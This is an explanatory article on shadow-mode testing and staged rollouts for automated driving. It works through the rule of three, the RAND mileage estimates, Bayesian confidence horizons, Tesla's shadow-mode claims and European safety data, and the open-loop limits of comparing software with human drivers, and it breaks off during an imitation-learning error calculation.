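# Shadow-mode testing and staged rollouts: how much safety can be learned before harm

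## Exposure, shadow mode and staged rollout

Shadow-mode testing and staged rollout are two ways to learn how safe a new automated system is before it can hurt many people. In shadow mode, the system runs in the background while a human does the job, and engineers record what it would have done. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to a small group of users or in one small area, then widens the release in steps as long as the results stay good. Tesla has used both for its driving software, and the self-driving taxi companies Waymo and Cruise began their services inside limited areas. AI developers use similar methods. In a replay test, they feed recorded real conversations to an unreleased model and examine its answers, which no user receives. Under staged access, they give a model to employees, testers or vetted organisations first, and to the public later or not at all.

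All of these methods are meant to let developers learn about a system while few people are at risk. But the worst failures of a fairly good system are rare, so it takes a great deal of activity to observe one. We can calculate how much with simple arithmetic.

### The terms

Exposure is the amount of real activity in which the system's own actions can harm someone. The natural unit is miles for a car, messages for a chatbot and tasks for an AI agent. A hundred robotaxis each driving 50 miles a day add 5,000 miles of exposure daily. The same software adds no exposure when it runs in the background of a hundred cars driven by people.

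In shadow mode, software runs on live sensor data without controlling the vehicle, and the car records what the software would have done. For example, a driver brakes for a pedestrian, and the log shows that the software would have braked a second later. Tesla announced a shadow mode in 2016. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, reproduced by Automotive Testing Technology International, it said that features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". The recording is useful because developers can compare the software's decisions with the driver's. The lawyer Pauly explains in *Shadow mode as the next step towards driverless cars* that they do this partly to discover odd situations that nobody had thought of. Shadow mode is an open-loop test, which means that the system's outputs do not change what happens next, as they do in a closed-loop test such as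 a car driving itself.

A staged rollout releases a system to a small group or area first and widens the release in steps. A carmaker might send an update to 1,000 customers in March and, if crash reports stay low, to 10,000 in April.

When a rollout expands place by place, developers usually limit it with a geofence, a mapped boundary outside which an automated vehicle will not operate. A geofenced robotaxi might serve the city centre but not the airport. The geofence is one part of the operational design domain, the full set of conditions for which engineers designed a feature. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature designed for one particular neighbourhood in good weather.

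Driver assistance is automation that steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible and must watch the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and maintains its following distance on a congested freeway while the driver stays ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2, from the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE itself calls Level 2 "partial driving automation" and uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but people commonly use the term for Level 2 as well.

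### Ways of testing, in order of exposure

In simulation, the software drives a virtual car, so nobody can get hurt. Engineers can repeat a scene a thousand times, but they have to invent the scenes or rebuild them from recordings. Shadow mode also keeps exposure at zero, and it uses real traffic.

Exposure begins with supervised use, where the software acts and a person stands by to correct it. In a development vehicle, that person is a safety driver. BSI's *Safety driver* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines a safety driver as someone at the controls who watches the surroundings, recognises difficult situations and is ready to drive when needed. A customer using driver assistance does much the same job. In either case, harm usually occurs only when the software makes a mistake and the person fails to correct it, so a good record under supervision reflects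 how well the two perform together.

The next stage is limited unsupervised use, typically a driverless service inside a geofence. The line between supervised and unsupervised use is blurry because some operators keep a safety monitor on board, an employee who can stop or take over the vehicle. Others employ teleoperators, who drive the vehicle remotely, unlike remote staff who only advise its software. General release, to anyone who wants the system and wherever it works, has the most exposure.

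*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of engineers at several companies, found that these companies may return to earlier test environments as the software and test scenarios change. The engineers also replay logs from real roads to extend their tests, and they use proving grounds to test real vehicles and sensors in controlled conditions away from the public.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed a long run with no harm at all. How bad could it still be?

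Let $p$ be the chance of harm on any one mile, the same on every mile and independent from one mile to the next. The chance of $N$ clean miles in a row is then $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at luck of one in twenty, so the largest $p$ still compatible with the run solves

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/N$. The rule of three states this result: if no event occurs in $N$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/N$. After 3,000 trips without an injury, we can be 95% confident that injuries happen on fewer than one trip in 1,000.

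"95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% probability of being better than the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the system, and the rule of three does not use one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars must cover about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would allow no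 statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. For deaths, the rule of three supports her claim, because after 10 million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers.

Rates of less severe events can be tested in far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation a test fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. It can therefore establish something about ordinary collisions within months, long before it can do so for deaths.

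The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths and shows only that the cars are no worse than average. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the safer cars about 99. Counts of that size vary by ten or so through chance alone, so a smaller sample could not reliably tell them apart.

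Critics have disputed some details of these estimates. In 2016, the blog Driverless Future argued for counting fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This changes the estimate only slightly, from 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the billion-mile estimates from RAND and two companies rely on the Gaussian bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which was derived without the bell curve. It also has little effect on the 11 billion figure, because Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only for cases with more than 30 events, and this one has about 99.

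They concluded that developers cannot prove such cars safe by test driving before release, and that pilot studies may be an essential step before widespread use. They were in effect recommending staged rollout, but they did not establish what a small first stage would find.

### A common fault and a rare fault

Suppose a system with two faults drives 1 million miles in the first stage of its rollout. The common fault harms someone once every 10,000 miles on average, and the rare fault once every 10 million. If nobody fixes either fault, the numbers are as follows:

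| Miles driven | Harms from the common fault (expected) | Harms from the rare fault (expected) | Chance that the rare fault has appeared at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Staging works very well for the common fault. The fault would appear about 100 times in the first stage, but the company would notice it far sooner, because there is a 95% chance that it appears at least once in the first 30,000 miles. A company that stops at the first harm would discover the fault after one accident or a handful, whereas an immediate release over 100 million miles could cause thousands.

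The rare fault's chance of appearing in the first million miles is $1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 9.5%, so about nine times out of ten the company sees no sign of it and widens the release. The fault is then a latent failure, meaning one that is present in a released system but has not yet shown itself. By 100 million miles, it has caused about ten harms on average.

The company also could not have ruled out a higher rate of harm. By the rule of three, a first million miles without harm is compatible with up to three harms per million miles, thirty times the rate of the rare fault. At that rate, a jump to 100 million miles would cause about 300 harms.

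Even when a staged rollout cannot reveal a rare fault any sooner, it can limit the harm between the first accident and the fix by keeping the fleet's weekly mileage low. Engineers need time to diagnose the accident, and the cars may keep driving meanwhile. If the fleet covers 1 million miles a week, a four-week investigation adds 0.4 expected harms from the rare fault. At 50 million miles a week, it adds 20.

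A large customer fleet can record 100 million miles in shadow mode without exposing anyone to risk from the system's decisions. But shadow mode finds only the faults that an engineer can recognise from a decision that never took effect.

### The formal case for widening in steps

Kalra and Paddock assume that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. Real developers know more than that, or they would not start operating it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, reliability researchers at City, University of London, started from this point in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). They use "bootstrapping" for the everyday practice in which a little confidence justifies a little operation, and the clean record then adds confidence that justifies more. They wanted to know how much more operation the added confidence justifies.

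They also ask how likely the next stretch of operation is to pass without an accident, rather than whether the accident rate is below some tiny number. This is a far more modest claim, and it is the one someone needs when deciding whether to widen a release.

The argument requires only one prior belief, the probability $P$ that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. With probability $1-P$, it has such a fault, which causes mishaps at an unknown frequency. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a full probability distribution over that frequency. Bishop and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes whatever frequency makes the forecast worst.

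Suppose the system has driven $T$ miles cleanly and the next stage is $k$ times as long. Write $x$ for the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first $T$ miles. By Bayes' theorem the probability of a clean next stage is

$$\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

and the guaranteed figure is the lowest value this takes for any $x$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose $P$ is 90%, the clean record is 1 million miles and the next stage is 5 million. A frequent fault would almost certainly have shown up already, and an extremely rare one will probably not show up in the next stage either. The fault most likely to go unseen so far and then cause harm in the next stage lies in between, at roughly one harm in 2.7 million miles. It had about a 69% chance of causing no harm in the first million miles and has about an 84% chance of causing harm in the next 5 million. The clean record has cut the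 probability of such a fault from 10% to about 7%, and 84% of 7% is 6%, so the probability of a clean next stage is at least 94%, whatever the true frequency. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the distance over which the required confidence holds, and it lengthens with every clean mile.

The horizon depends heavily on the prior. To reach 95% confidence in a next stage as long as the past record, a company needs a prior of 82%. It needs 92% for a stage five times as long and 95% for one a hundred times as long. In the last case the prior is the same as the final confidence, so a company that goes from 1 million miles to 100 million is relying almost entirely on what it believed before the first stage. This is the paper's strongest argument for small steps, and it agrees with the table of the two faults above.

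Adding vehicles also shortens the horizon in months, because a larger fleet uses up the same number of vehicle-months sooner. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles for a closed industrial site run without incident for 24 months, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for five vehicles. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, which leaves managers more time to react.

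The paper also gives a more cautious example, for a road car. Evidence from simulation, test tracks and verification has made a decision-maker 80% sure that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and the decision-maker wants 90% confidence in each stage. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as the cars have already done without an accident. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 accident-free vehicle-months justify another 39, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars. The first month has no earlier driving to support it, so the safety case for people on the road depends on the 80% confidence alone.

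### Where the prior comes from, and why nothing may change

The proof is sound, but it shifts the burden of evidence from the mileage to the prior, and priors about complicated machines have a poor record. Bishop and colleagues themselves recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments turned out badly wrong. Strigini's workshop slides (2025) show how a small doubt can dominate the overall risk. If one is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in ten million, but there is a 10% probability that it is one in a hundred, the overall chance is about one in a thousand.

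A belief in zero faults is plausible for a self-moving factory crane with a simple emergency brake. The paper does not claim this for a road car run by machine learning, so its road example assumes a small accident rate instead of zero. This substitution holds only for a short early period, about 100 vehicle-months in that case. After that, the assumed rate limits what anyone can conclude. Someone who starts from a bound of one mishap in 1,000 trips can never infer a lower rate by this method, even after a billion trips without a mishap. Lowering the bound requires better simulation or verification. A single mishap also wipes out the confidence gained by this method. According to the paper, that is reasonable in the early days but inadequate for a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe car will eventually crash.

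The formula also assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same, because it uses one failure rate for both past and future miles. A clean record therefore doesn't automatically carry over to updated software, or from summer roads to winter ones. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. This is a particular problem for staged rollout, because widening a release usually brings new districts, users and weather. The proof covers adding cars inside the same geofence, but it covers opening a second city only if someone can show that the second city is no harder.

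The assumption that all past evidence is fully relevant is rarely true, but one of the researchers in this line of work defended it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety. If a claim fails even under these ideal conditions, it was overoptimistic, and finding that out takes little effort. This is a convincing way to catch exaggerated claims but a weaker reason to expand a rollout, since passing under ideal conditions proves little about real ones.

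For cars that receive frequent updates, the model strictly applies only between one update and the next. It can cover several updates if the developer shows convincingly that each change leaves safety no worse, because the old record then errs on the pessimistic side. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later results by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carry evidence across a change by assuming the change was an improvement. Somebody still has to justify that assumption for each update. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to remove defects from machine-learning systems may simply move the failure rate up and down with no definite downward trend.

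## Tesla's shadow mode: the claims and the evidence

In October 2016, Tesla announced that it would run its self-driving software in shadow mode in customers' cars and count the crashes that the software would have prevented or caused. The count would give Tesla a reason to trust the software before it had a driving record. Tesla later also used the term "shadow mode" for two more modest activities, collecting training data and checking individual predictions. It has disclosed much more about those than about the crash count.

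### The 2016 announcement

On 19 October 2016, Tesla said that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving. The software was not ready, so it would start in shadow mode. Chief executive Elon Musk said in a conference call that the cars would record when the software might have avoided an accident and when it might have caused one, as Chapman reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (2016). Musk hoped one day to show regulators a statistically significant amount of this data, at which point, he said, "we can allow it to take action."

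According to The Verge's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), Elon Musk expected shadow-mode data to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars". The cars would log false positives, such as braking for an obstacle that isn't there, and false negatives, such as failing to brake for one that is. After a real crash, Tesla could check whether the software would have avoided it.

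To show a lower accident rate, Tesla would need to count both the crashes its software would have prevented and the crashes it would have caused. Suppose that drivers crash 100 times over some distance, and that the software would have avoided 60 of those crashes but caused 50 others where the drivers had no trouble. Its total would be 40 + 50 = 90, only slightly below the drivers' 100. Tesla could find the 60 by reviewing real crashes, but the 50 are much harder to find because no crash occurred, and someone has to judge from a log what would have happened.

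Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* described a broader comparison. The cars would log every instance in which Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and Tesla would compare these with what the drivers did. This would give Tesla far more data than crash records, because drivers make decisions constantly and rarely crash. Tesla had about 220 million miles of data from Autopilot-equipped cars at the time. By the company's 2025 figures, manually driven Teslas in North America have roughly one crash with an airbag deployment per 2 million miles. At that rate, 220 million miles would include only about 110 such crashes.

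### The letters to California

Every year, companies with a California permit to test autonomous vehicles must report their disengagements, the times a human had to take over. For 2016, Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 autonomous miles, or about one every three miles, according to BloombergNEF. Electrek noted that most of that driving was related to making a demonstration video.

Tesla reported that it did no autonomous testing on California's public roads in 2017 and therefore had no disengagements. In a letter to the Department of Motor Vehicles with the report, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company presented shadow mode as its alternative. It said that hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars were testing autonomous technology in this way, and that it could use "billions of miles of real-world driving data" to develop its system. It said it could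 compare self-driving features both with Autopilot and with how people actually drive, and argued that this approach was more efficient than relying on a small number of test vehicles in a few places. Tesla also said that it did autonomous testing elsewhere, including on public roads outside California.

The mileage is plausible, since 200,000 cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would cover 2 billion miles in a year. But the letter does not show that self-driving software ran in the background for all those miles. "Driving data" could include ordinary records of speed, steering and braking. Tesla also gave no results, such as how often its software disagreed with drivers or how many of those disagreements would have ended in a crash.

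In 2016, Musk presented shadow mode as a way to prove to regulators that the software was safe. But by the time of the letter, Tesla presented it mainly as a way to develop the software, and as the reason it had no test miles to report. In its letter for 2019, Tesla reported a single autonomous run without disengagements and again pointed to shadow mode and to testing outside California, according to Electrek.

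### How a car checks a prediction

The most detailed public account came from Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, at an investor event in April 2019. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) summarises his general approach as finding a network's inaccuracies, using them to train it better, and then running it in shadow mode. His main example was the cut-in, when a car in a neighbouring lane moves in front of the Tesla. The process works as follows:

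1. Engineers program customers' cars to look for moments when another car moves into their lane. Each time, the car saves a clip of about ten seconds and uploads it.
2. The end of the clip shows that the other car cut in, so nobody has to label the earlier frames by hand. Engineers train a network to predict the cut-in from those frames, and it learns to use clues such as a blinker, a slow drift or a slight change of angle.
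3. Tesla sends the network to customers' cars in shadow mode. The network continuously predicts whether nearby cars will cut in.
4. A few seconds after each prediction, another program checks whether the other car has in fact moved into the lane.
5. When the prediction was wrong, the car uploads the clip. Engineers add these failures to the training data, retrain the network and send out the new version.

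With enough predictions, engineers can measure how accurately the network predicts cut-ins. Suppose it predicts 1,000 cut-ins, of which 900 happen, and misses another 300. Its precision, the share of predictions that came true, is 90%. Its recall, the share of real cut-ins it predicted, is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. A car relying on the network would brake for no reason if precision were low and brake late if recall were low.

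This is a sound test because the prediction is about another driver. That driver doesn't know about the network and behaves the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong, so what the driver does a few seconds later shows whether it was correct. A decision to brake or change lanes can't be checked this way if the car never carries it out.

At a 2021 workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, Karpathy described how Tesla, having removed the radar from its newer cars, developed a network to judge distance and speed from cameras alone. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR ‘21* reports that the fleet was running 221 triggers, which are hand-written rules for which scenes a car should save. Engineers deployed a network in shadow mode, observed its predictions, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into new tests, added similar scenes to the training data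 and retrained. They went through this loop seven times before the first release. The final dataset held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes.

Tesla labelled this dataset using hindsight, human annotators, the old radar sensors and very large networks that were too slow to run in a car.

A million ten-second videos come to about 2,800 hours. At an average of 40 miles per hour, that is roughly 110,000 miles of driving, or about one ten-thousandth of a billion miles. The fleet was useful mostly for selecting unusual scenes. A hundred engineers' cars could record 110,000 miles in a few weeks, but mostly on uneventful roads, while a million customers' cars can save just the unusual scenes that match the triggers.

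Musk described the process more loosely. At the 2019 event he said that Autopilot's network was in training whether or not Autopilot was on, and New Atlas quotes him as adding, "Every mile it's driven, at hardware v2 or above, it's being trained." CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* treated this as the definitive answer to a question its writer had asked experts for years without finding anyone who knew. But Musk's claim fits poorly with Karpathy's description. According to one viewer's summary of his talk, in the discussion thread *Tesla Live Stream*, Karpathy said that more of the same data doesn't help much and that a network needs the right kind. Cars save the scenes that match a trigger, and training takes place at Tesla, so an ordinary mile on an empty road probably contributes nothing to the network's training.

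### What the evidence supports

Tesla's use of shadow mode to collect training data is well documented. Karpathy explained the method twice in public and gave the numbers of triggers, clips and rounds. No outsider has audited Tesla's figures, but they are specific and describe a sensible way to build a dataset.

There is also good evidence that Tesla uses shadow mode to test single predictions. The cut-in example is a complete test with a clear criterion for success, and the seven rounds in 2021 suggest that Tesla tested this way routinely. The evidence about results is weaker. Karpathy said that the camera-only system had better precision and recall than the one with radar, but those measure how well the software perceives the road. A system can perceive the road well and still drive badly, for instance by pulling out into a gap that it measured correctly but that was too small.

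The evidence is weakest for the claim that Tesla compares its software's whole driving decisions with those of human drivers. Tesla told the California regulator that it could make such comparisons, and Musk described them to reporters, but neither gave a result. Karpathy's examples concern what other cars will do and what the cameras show. None involves the software planning a whole manoeuvre and Tesla scoring that plan against what the driver did.

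Some Tesla owners have looked into the software on their cars, and in 2018 members of the Tesla Motors Club forum argued about this claim in the thread *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*. One anonymous participant, whom another took to be a software engineer, wrote that shadow mode as Musk described it "does not exist and never existed". The post included no code, logs or explanation of how the writer knew this. Another participant, who seems to have had access to the code, mentioned disabled features and took them as a sign that Tesla was developing more advanced versions, but this has little bearing on shadow mode.

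Others in the thread disagreed with the denial. One replied that there was plenty of proof of data collection, and that it would be easy to write a trigger for cases where the driver doesn't do what the software would have done, such as driving straight on when the software would have stopped. Another cited BigD0g, a forum member who had described how the latest version drove and had written that Tesla was definitely tracking cases in which the driver did one thing and the car "wanted to do something else". If so, Tesla was logging disagreements, as Teslarati had described, but that log still wouldn't be a count of crashes prevented and caused.

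None of this is strong evidence. The participants were mostly anonymous, they asserted more than they showed, and they were discussing software that is now eight years old. We could learn more from a careful inspection of a car, because a car that compares decisions must run the planning software while a person drives, and must store or send the output. But nothing in the car would reveal whether Tesla ran newer software on uploaded recordings at its own data centre. No participant in the thread cited sworn testimony, and no Tesla engineer seems to have publicly confirmed or denied under oath that the comparison took place. The claim is unproven, but the forum's objections do not refute it.

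### The evidence for European approval

If Tesla had a convincing comparison from shadow mode, its application to sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Europe would be an obvious place to use it. This driver-assistance system, which can also change lanes and make turns, breaks several existing European rules, so Tesla has applied for exemptions under an EU provision for new technology. It presents its safety case in *Article 39*, an online dashboard named after that provision.

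The dashboard's eight studies cover the distribution of mileage, indirect signs of danger (such as emergency braking), lane changes, driver fatigue, collisions, test driving by Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe, repeated runs on fixed routes, and driving speed relative to traffic. None compares the software's shadow-mode decisions with what human drivers did.

The collision study is the most important. It covers January to October 2025, and Tesla spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. A major collision is one in which an airbag or a similar restraint deploys. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, so a last-moment takeover by the driver does not improve the system's record. The table shows major collisions per million miles, and a ratio below 1 means the rate was lower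 with Full Self-Driving. The manually driven cars are all Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Full Self-Driving, North America | Manual, North America | Ratio | Manual, Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.252 | 0.57 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.454 | 0.84 |
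| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.96 |

Within North America, cars using Full Self-Driving had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the road, and 48% to 59% fewer minor ones. These differences are far too large to be chance, as the system covered 1.9 billion miles in those ten months.

The advantage shrinks against European drivers, who crash less often. On highways the rates are nearly identical, and on local roads the 4% difference could easily be due to chance. In one place Tesla claims that its point estimates are better than those for European manual driving on every type of road, although its own figure for highways is 1.002. The comparison is also between use of the system on American roads and manual driving on European roads, because customers in Europe were not yet using the system.

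Tesla acknowledges the main weakness of the collision study, which separates the data by type of road but does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easier moments. The company therefore asks readers to treat the ratios as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

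The choice of driving conditions can lower the crash ratio even if the software is no safer than the driver. Suppose that crashes are three times as frequent in difficult conditions as in easy ones, whoever is driving. If 10% of Full Self-Driving miles but 40% of manual miles are difficult, the relative crash rates are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for Full Self-Driving and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 for manual driving, a ratio of 0.67. The choice of conditions could therefore account for much of a ratio of 0.60. Explaining the ratio of 0.31 on arterial roads would take a far bigger difference, so some of the benefit there may well be real.

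The cars also differ, because the Full Self-Driving figures come only from cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group includes all Teslas with active safety features. The study of lane changes has better-matched groups, since both come from Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to Full Self-Driving. On highways, it found 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with the system and 528 in 106 million without it, about a hundredth of the rate. Better driving alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, which suggests that people made the more awkward lane changes themselves.

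All of these figures describe a car with a human supervisor. Tesla itself argues that nobody should judge the system by its manoeuvres alone, because the driver's ability to take over is part of what makes it safe. That is a fair argument for approving a supervised system, but it also means that the ratios cannot show how the software would perform in control of the car, which was Musk's question in 2016.

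### Test drives in place of shadow mode

In Europe, where customers could not yet use the system, Tesla employed trained operators to test it. They covered about a million miles, and Tesla attributes no collisions to the software's performance. At the rates in Tesla's European data, manually driven customer cars would have had about one major or minor collision over the same distance and mix of roads. So even if the supervised system was only as safe as an ordinary Tesla driver, there was about a 35% chance of no collisions. The operators also drove about 2 million miles manually to collect training data, and had no collisions then either. Their record may be due as much to careful professional driving as to the software.

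The emergency-braking data from the same European tests is mostly favourable. On highways, arterial roads and urban collectors, automatic emergency braking activated 70% to 97% less often per mile than in manually driven cars. On local roads it activated slightly more often, 683 times per million miles against 654. Tesla points out that this rests on 37 activations in 54,000 miles, too few to draw a conclusion from. But European driving differs a good deal from American driving on narrow local streets, and the tests show no improvement there.

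The fixed routes come closest to a controlled test. Operators drove set courses through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen 611 times, and Tesla scored how the system handled each junction, crossing or roundabout, counting a failure if the operator had to take over to keep the car safe or within the law. The system passed about 99% of 233,000 tests, with no events that Tesla classed as safety-critical. It did worst at keeping out of bus lanes and at stop signs, where it failed about 7% of the time. Overall, it failed nearly 2,300 tests, or almost four per run, although one takeover at a busy junction may count more than once. The system was capable but needed an attentive driver. Tesla broke the results down by weather and time of day, which it could not do for the fleet, but it cautions that the routes are not representative of ordinary driving.

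Shadow mode seems well suited to this situation. Between January and October 2025, Tesla's European customers drove 7.8 billion miles by hand in cars with active safety features, and had 2,229 major collisions. In North America, such cars had 12,668. Tesla could have checked whether its software would have avoided each crash, which is half of the count that Musk announced. It may lack recordings of what the software would have done, or it may have found the results too unreliable to publish.

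The dashboard mentions other documents that Tesla gave to the authorities, on subjects such as driver monitoring and driver education, so regulators may have seen more than the public has. But Tesla does not appear to have published the crash comparison it promised in 2016. It relies instead on data from driving in which the software was in control and a person supervised. In those ten months of 2025, cars in North America had 382 major collisions with Full Self-Driving active within the five seconds before the collision. Tesla does not say how many of them the software caused.

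## What a silent comparison with human drivers can and cannot measure

Tesla's promised crash count depended on shadow-mode logs, which record only the software's planned action and what happened while a person drove instead. When the software and the driver disagree, the logs are sometimes enough to calculate how the software's action would have affected the car and the people around it, but in other cases they are not enough, no matter how good the sensors are.

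### Why shadow mode is an open-loop test

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) explains that closed-loop tests differ from open-loop tests by including feedback. In a closed loop, the software steers slightly left, the car moves left, the cameras show the lane from further left, and the software makes its next decision from that view.

In shadow mode, the driver decides where the car goes and so what the sensors record next. If the software would have turned left at a junction but the driver goes straight on, the next ten seconds of sensor data come from the road the driver took, and the log contains nothing about how the software would have handled the turn. Replay tests of language models have the same limit, because the recorded users were responding to a different model from the one being tested.

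Other road users also react to what a car does. A driver may brake when a car edges into her lane, and a pedestrian may step back from the kerb. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) calls the open loop a major drawback of shadow mode because the recording cannot show how surrounding traffic would have responded to the software's driving, especially in complex scenes with many kinds of road user. The paper concludes that a reliable safety assessment has to close the loop.

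### A late brake and a lane change

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a broken-down lorry in its lane. The driver brakes hard and stops 20 metres short. According to the log, the software would have started braking 0.4 seconds later. In that time the car covers 0.4 × 30 = 12 metres, so if the software had braked as hard as the driver, the car would have stopped 8 metres short.

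If the driver had stopped only 5 metres short of the lorry, the software would have needed another 7 metres to stop. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have hit the lorry at √(2 × 7 × 7), or about 10 metres per second.

This calculation is reliable because the lorry doesn't react to anything. The sensor data is slightly wrong, since the driver had already been braking for 0.4 seconds when the software would have braked, but that changes the car's position by only about half a metre.

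Suppose a driver stays behind a slow van, while the software would have moved into the next lane, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling 5 metres per second faster. In the log, that car goes past without incident. If its driver had not reacted to the lane change, the two cars would have collided after 3 seconds. If she had reacted after one second and braked gently at 2 m/s², the gap would have shrunk by 5 metres before she braked and by another 6.25 metres while she slowed to match the car ahead, leaving nearly 4 metres. If she had taken two seconds to react, the same braking would not have prevented a collision.

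If the software would have cut in front of another driver but the person at the wheel didn't, the outcome depends on how the other driver would have reacted. The recording doesn't contain her reaction, because she had nothing to react to. Engineers can estimate it from other drives in which a person did cut in, but then they are relying on a model of how drivers behave.

When the software and the driver disagree, the driver may be the one who is wrong. Weber and colleagues cite German statistics for 2016 to 2020 in which drivers had misbehaved in about two thirds of accidents. If a driver runs a red light and the software would have stopped, the disagreement counts in the software's favour. Many other disagreements are matters of driving style. A driver who likes to follow closely will constantly disagree with software that keeps a longer gap.

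Engineers therefore need a better standard than whoever happens to be driving. *Verification and validation*, a web page about research on silent testing, proposes a model of a "careful and competent" driver. If that driver would avoid a collision and the software would not, the software is at fault. This comparison is fairer, but it requires a closed-loop test because both the model and the software have to drive through the scenario.

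Agreement can also mislead. If the driver and the software would both pass a parked bus too fast to stop for a child stepping out, the log records no disagreement for anyone to examine.

### Small errors that build up

A car makes many decisions every second, and each one starts from where the earlier ones left the car. Suppose the software has a bias that points the car 0.2 degrees too far left. At 30 metres per second, the car drifts left by about 10 centimetres every second. A car in a motorway lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, so it leaves its lane within ten seconds unless the software corrects the drift.

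In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car centred, and the log repeatedly shows only a tiny difference between the driver's steering and the software's. The log doesn't show whether the software would steer back from half a metre off centre, because the driver never put the car there.

The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where software learns a task by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step, in situations that the expert reaches, and let $T$ be the number of steps. Assume the worst, that after its first error the software is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first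 error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils $T-t+1$ steps, including the one where it occurs. The expected number of spoiled steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$, though it can never exceed $T$. The table shows the numbers for software that makes ten decisions a second and has a one in a thousand chance of error at each.

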